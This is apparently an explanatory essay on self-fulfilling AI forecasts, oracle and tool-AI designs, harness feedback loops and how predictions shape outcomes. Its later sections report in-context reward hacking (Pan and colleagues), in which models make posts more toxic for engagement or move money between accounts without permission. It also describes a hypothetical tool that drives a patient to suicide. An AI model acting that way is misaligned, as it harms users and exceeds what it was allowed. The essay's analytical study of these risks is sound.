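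The computation starts with 0.4, then repeatedly adds the values that result from reactions to those already included and fills any gaps. The interval grows from 0.4 alone to 0.4–0.5, then to 0.4–0.55 and 0.4–0.575, approaching a limit of 0.4–0.6. The lower end is the counterfactual oracle's answer, and the upper end is the forecast that retraining reaches.

The interval doesn't tell a driver who would fill up early only if a shortage were more likely than not whether to do so. Its width doesn't come from ignorance, since the oracle knows exactly what effect each single-number forecast would have. If drivers act on any part of the interval, the chance of a shortage is between 50% and 60%, and if they act on the midpoint, it is 55%. The lower half applies only if they ignore the answer. Labeling the two ends as the chance if nobody reacts and the chance if everyone expects 60% might be more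 useful, though drivers could react differently to the labels.

A wide interval is also harder to check. An interval from 40% to 60% is consistent with any shortage rate in that range, so even a long record would not show that an oracle's upper end should have been 55%.

The interval can do harm if vagueness alarms people. Suppose drivers react to the midpoint, but each percentage point of width also adds half a point to the chance of a shortage. This breaks Heitzig's condition on ranges. The smallest self-consistent interval is now 0.4–0.8, and when drivers hear it, the chance of a shortage is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The town runs short as often as it did when a consequence-aware predictor published 1, although nobody wanted that outcome. A single forecast of 0.6 would have kept the chance at 0.6.

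When drivers avoid a road because they expect a jam, a higher forecast lowers the chance of a jam, which violates the condition on single forecasts. A smallest interval still exists, but the correct forecast is no longer at one end. If a jam has an 80% chance without any forecast (an invented figure) and drivers don't overreact to ranges, the interval is 50–80%, and the correct single forecast of 60% lies inside it.

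### Is there really no choice left?

Only the oracle's designers have anything to choose. If the founder's chance without any answer is 0.4, and investors don't overreact to ranges, the interval is 0.1–0.4, and she never hears that 0.9 would also have come true. If her chance without an answer were 0.85, the interval would be 0.85–0.9. The starting point is now at least a fact about her situation rather than an arbitrary number in a program.

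In Heitzig's version of the example, a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the startup's chances towards 0.4. The smallest set then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. He also offers a more even-handed rule, which always includes every individual forecast that would come true. It gives a range from 0.10 to 0.90, which is nearly useless to someone deciding whether to invest. He leaves open which rule is better, so someone must still decide which range the founder hears. In the petrol town, both rules give the same interval.

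Heitzig suggests using his rule as one of the Scaffold's audited criteria. The Scaffold publishes one answer and his method gives a set, so the two are not yet fully compatible. A set would suit the Guardrail better, because the Guardrail could approve an action if even the highest estimate of harm in the set was low, and otherwise refuse the action or pass it to someone else.

Developers could train the network only to predict one probability for each possible report, and leave an ordinary search to assemble the set. They could score the network on the report that the oracle actually made, as long as no learning signal passed back through the search. However, only that report gets an outcome. To find the smallest set, the search must also use the network's estimates for thousands of reports that nobody has published. Heitzig doesn't yet know how to make those estimates reliable.

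## What changes when people or programs act on the answers?

A petrol forecast affects the town only if drivers react to it, but people who ask an oracle for a plan or design usually intend to carry it out. So even a search that does not model the effects of its own output can do serious damage.

Suppose a chemist asks a program for the compound that kills the most tumour cells in a simulation, and 1 in 1,000 of the possible compounds is a poison that kills every cell it touches. The poisons score highest because the score doesn't count harm to healthy cells. The best of 1,000 random candidates has a 63% chance of being a poison, and the best of 10,000 is almost certain to be one. The program doesn't model the chemist and has no goal of poisoning people, but the more candidates it tests, the more likely it is to return a compound that does harm the score doesn't count.

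Even with a safety check that removes 99% of the poisons, the best of 10,000 candidates is a poison about 10% of the time, and the best of a million is almost always a poison.

### A cure that leaves out a plague

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a similar case, a cancer scenario that leaves out a plague. Byrnes also imagines that the operators reject this scenario and ask for the next one. That one sounds pretty good, but the chemical it describes also starts a plague when they inject it into the first patient. This didn't especially worry Byrnes, because the operators could check each scenario's probability and ask follow-up questions.

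The probability check mostly measures how likely people are to try a treatment without the oracle's advice. Suppose scientists have a 5% chance of making a compound within ten years, and the compound would then have a 90% chance of starting a plague. The scenario's probability is 4.5%, which passes any reasonable threshold. An operator who makes the compound on the oracle's advice raises the risk to 90%. A real cure that nobody is likely to think of fails the check, though such cures are the main reason for asking an oracle. Detailed scenarios are also less likely to pass, since adding twenty independent details, each with a probability of one half, makes a scenario about a million times less probable.

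Follow-up questions are more useful, but their wording matters. Byrnes would ask what happens to lifespan "if someone rolls out this therapy". In a predictor's training records, most therapies that reach patients have passed clinical trials. Suppose 10% of new compounds are lethal, and trials stop 99% of the lethal ones and none of the others. Then only about 0.1% of the therapies that reach patients are lethal. The predictor could correctly report 0.1%, but an operator who skips the trial faces a 10% risk. Operators would have to ask about the rollout as an intervention, as Bengio and colleagues do for published forecasts.

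Someone must also think of the right question. Asking about lifespan would expose a plague but not a drug that makes people infertile. And every follow-up goes to the same model, so if it is wrong about how the compound spreads, all its answers may be wrong in the same way. A clinical trial doesn't depend on the model, but in Byrnes's case giving the compound to even one patient would be too dangerous.

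In these examples, the search's designer chose a criterion that leaves out healthy people, and the operator chose to act on the result. The search itself doesn't steer anyone towards a plague. But it is hard to hold operators responsible for acting on a result if they can't understand what they are choosing.

### The argument over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting what he called *tool AI*. His example, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Users who don't like that route can change the settings and get another, and the program has no goal that misleading them would serve.

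According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, and so could leave out the execution.

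He also answered some objections. A tool that needed more data would explain what to collect and why, because it treats the data it already has as fixed. A tool could help improve its own design for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool. People racing for power might build an agent anyway, but he doubted they would slow down to use the institute's safety theory either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied later that year. He argued that the idea of showing people plans must be specified mathematically, however safe it sounds in English. The program must choose among explanations of its plan. If it models the user and picks the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the facts, it is already selecting outputs for their effects on a person.

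One participant imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. In another discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a participant explained that the answer counts as a success because it is technically correct and cheap, and that the suicide does not affect the score. A planner like Google Maps doesn't predict how users react to what it displays, so nothing would lead it to select this answer.

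A commenter on Karnofsky's objection pointed out an ambiguity that seems to me the crux. The tool has to predict the outcome of each candidate plan, but Karnofsky's two steps don't specify whether this means the outcome if people carry out the plan or the outcome if the tool displays it. Suppose a clinic wants to help smokers quit. One course works for 90% of the people who follow it, but only 20% would follow it. Another works for 60%, and 90% would follow it. A tool that assumes people will carry out the plan recommends the first course, while one that predicts the effect of displaying it recommends the second, which would help 54% of smokers instead of 18%. The second tool is more useful to the clinic, but it would also favour a course that people follow only because its description frightened them.

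Yudkowsky doubted that users could check the plans of a very capable tool. The only justification available for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, would be a search tree with billions of branches. A DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer might be just as hard to verify. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't work the way he thinks, yet he can use and question its results through its display. They disagreed in the same way about the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings. Yudkowsky thought its blend of 107 algorithms would make its recommendations hard to explain, while Karnofsky suspected its engineers had good interfaces for understanding them.

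Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the best design, but thought that building one safely would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also noted that most software acts without anyone approving the action first, as when a car corrects a skid.

Karnofsky was right that finding an answer and acting on it are separate steps. In many of today's AI agents, a language model returns text and a separate program decides what to do with it. A programmer can therefore turn a tool into an agent just by replacing the instruction to display the answer with one to execute it.

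### A program that feeds the results back

Engineers call the program around a model its *harness*. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a language model by itself is "open-loop", meaning it can correct its mistakes only if the harness feeds back what happened. Some systems execute plans without such feedback. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of HuggingGPT, which plans a whole sequence of tasks from the user's first request and doesn't revise it as results come in.

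With feedback, a predictor that only tries to be accurate can become part of a system that steers. Suppose a predictor estimates the chance of a petrol shortage for each number that the town hall might publish. The town hall wants shortages in 40% of weeks, perhaps because preventing more of them would cost too much. Every season, a short program does the following:

1. It asks the predictor how likely a shortage is under each possible published forecast.
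2. It publishes the forecast for which the estimate is closest to 40%.
3. At the end of the season, it adds the actual shortage rate to the predictor's input.

In the second season, roadworks delay deliveries and make shortages 10 percentage points more likely under any forecast. They end after the third season. The predictor assumes that next season's conditions will be like the last one's. Ignoring random variation, this is the result:

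| Season | Roadworks | Published forecast | Weeks with a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.2 | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | Yes | 0 | 40% |
| 4 | No | 0 | 30% |
| 5 | No | 0.2 | 40% |

The program and the predictor together pass the test for steering, because the published forecast changes to restore the shortage rate. The predictor only estimates what each forecast would lead to. If someone changed the program's target to 70%, the program would publish 0.8, and the same predictor would help cause more shortages.

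The predictor outputs its actual estimates, but the published forecasts are false. In the first season, the notice board lists a 20% chance of a shortage, but the town runs short in 40% of weeks. An auditor who examined only the predictor would miss this. Responsibility lies with whoever chose the target and let the program publish any number that would reach it.

The range of possible forecasts limits how much the loop can do. If roadworks made shortages 20 points more likely, even a forecast of 0 would leave the town short in 50% of weeks. Slow feedback can also widen swings in the shortage rate. If there were roadworks every other season, the program would always be correcting for the previous season, and the rate would alternate between 50% and 30%. If the town hall published 0.2 every season instead, the rate would alternate between 50% and 40%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing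 the Harness* argues that upgrading the model doesn't shorten such delays, because they depend on the harness. But a better predictor might notice the pattern and allow for the roadworks in advance.

### Loops with side effects that nobody asked for

The town hall's program had an explicit target. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues showed that language models in feedback loops can also cause harm that nobody asked for while pursuing a goal. In one example, a model writes posts to increase engagement on Twitter. It is shown its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In another, a model that has to pay an invoice gets an error message about insufficient funds and moves money from another account without permission.

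Pan and colleagues call this *in-context reward hacking* because it happens while the model is in use, without any change to its weights. They argue that tests on fixed datasets miss it, since the model's answer to one question doesn't affect the next question. Judging each answer separately could miss it too. If each rewrite made a post 5% more hostile, no single rewrite would stand out, but after 20 the post would be about 2.7 times as hostile.

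*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes these loops in more detail. It defines an episode in which a model with fixed weights repeatedly chooses an action and receives a result. Before each choice, the model sees a transcript of all its earlier actions and their results. Byrnes had argued that to learn how its decisions affect the world, a system needs to know both what it did and what happened because of it. He hoped to keep knowledge of its own actions out of the world model. A transcript supplies both, so even a model that began without any notion of its own effects could learn about them during a single task.

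*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) recommends prompts that require the model to acknowledge the last result before planning its next step. That should make a loop better at correcting errors, whatever its goal.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) studies loops in which a program repeatedly puts a model's output into a prompt and gives it back to the model. Such a loop might settle on a text that it keeps reproducing, much as the retrained petrol forecasts settled at 0.6. But it can't respond to a change in the town, because it receives no information from outside.

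Forecasters are now part of loops that take in news. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects news from 125 websites every day and writes forecasting questions that will be settled the next day. One team of AI models searches for evidence and another turns it into a forecast. The developers save the evidence while the question is still open, then train the forecasting team on it once they know the outcome, so the forecasting team can't influence the evidence it sees.

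Under this arrangement, training also rewards only forecasts made after the event, so none of them can have caused it. But if people had acted on the system's earlier, live forecast, the recorded outcome would include the effect of that forecast. Repeated training could then produce the same drift as in the petrol town.

Another part of the system studies the forecaster's failures and writes harder questions. The forecaster chose the right outcome on 53% of these, compared with 60% of the original questions. So this loop moves towards questions that are hard for the forecaster, whereas a predictor that sought low error for its own sake would prefer easy ones.

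### How far can a published forecast reach?

One of the questions in that system asked for the total weight lifted by the winner of a women's weightlifting final. Publishing a forecast would probably not change the answer much. A rough measure of a forecast's influence is how far the event's probability would move if the published number went from 0 to 1. In the petrol town, the probability would move by 50 percentage points.

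Chatbots' predictions probably have almost no effect on who wins a Nobel Prize. The German broadcaster DW asked nine chatbots to predict the 2026 winners, and Último Segundo's *Em quem os chats de IA apostam para o Prêmio Nobel?* (2026) published the results five days before the first announcement. Five chatbots picked the same three researchers for the medicine prize because of their work on GLP-1, the hormone behind drugs such as Ozempic. The favourites for chemistry and literature also got five votes each, and the favourite for physics got four. All the favourites lost, according to CityNews' *A list of this year’s Nobel Prize winners* (2026). The medicine prize went to three scientists whose work made it possible to switch neurons on and off with light.

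A correct forecast wouldn't have shown any influence either. Fifty professors choose the medicine laureates. iDNES.cz's *Padne Nobelova cena za Ozempic?* reports that the same three GLP-1 researchers were on this year's list of highly cited scientists from the analytics company Clarivate, and chatbots often draw on citation counts and such lists. If the professors had chosen these researchers, they and the chatbots could have been responding to the same scientific work.

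Forecasts can also suddenly become more accurate without affecting the event. In 2025, María Corina Machado was on no list of favourites for the Nobel Peace Prize. Bets placed a few hours before the announcement raised her chance on the betting site Polymarket to 67%, according to HotNews.ro's *Comitetul Nobel se pregătește să anunțe Premiile din 2026* (2026), and she won. The bets almost certainly came too late to influence the committee. By contrast, traders could make a published forecast of the Polymarket *price* come true within minutes.

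Whether a forecast changes who wins an election depends on how close the race is. Suppose a forecast of certain victory makes 1 in 1,000 of the leading candidate's supporters stay at home. If the candidate would have won by 550,000 votes to 450,000, losing 550 votes doesn't change the winner. If the result would have been 500,200 to 499,800, the same reaction removes about 500 votes, so the candidate loses and the forecast is wrong.

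Forecasts about patients can affect them through their doctors' decisions, as in the example where radiotherapy was withheld because of a model's prediction. Forecasts about research can similarly affect which studies are run. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used language models to predict the results of economics studies from their published plans, with 3,068 targets from 39 papers. It suggests that such forecasts could inform decisions about policy and research. A forecast may therefore determine whether anyone tests a job-training scheme, even though it doesn't change how well the scheme works.

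Suppose a funder pays only for trials of schemes with a high forecast. Trials reveal when a forecast was too optimistic, but nobody discovers that a scheme was wrongly forecast to fail, because it is never tried. A forecaster retrained on these trials would learn to be less optimistic but would rarely learn that it had been too pessimistic, so over time it might recommend fewer and fewer trials, even though nobody intended this. The funder could prevent it by also testing a few schemes chosen at random, and is probably the only party that can.

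Responsibility is harder to assign when many people consult AI systems privately. The nine chatbots came from different developers, yet five of them gave the same three names. If savers asked them which bank was about to fail and got similarly consistent answers, the savers could start a run on that bank. None of them would know how many others had received the same answer. A newspaper can decide not to publish a forecast, but a chatbot company doesn't make that decision for each answer. It would have to look for patterns across millions of conversations to find out that its model was moving a market.
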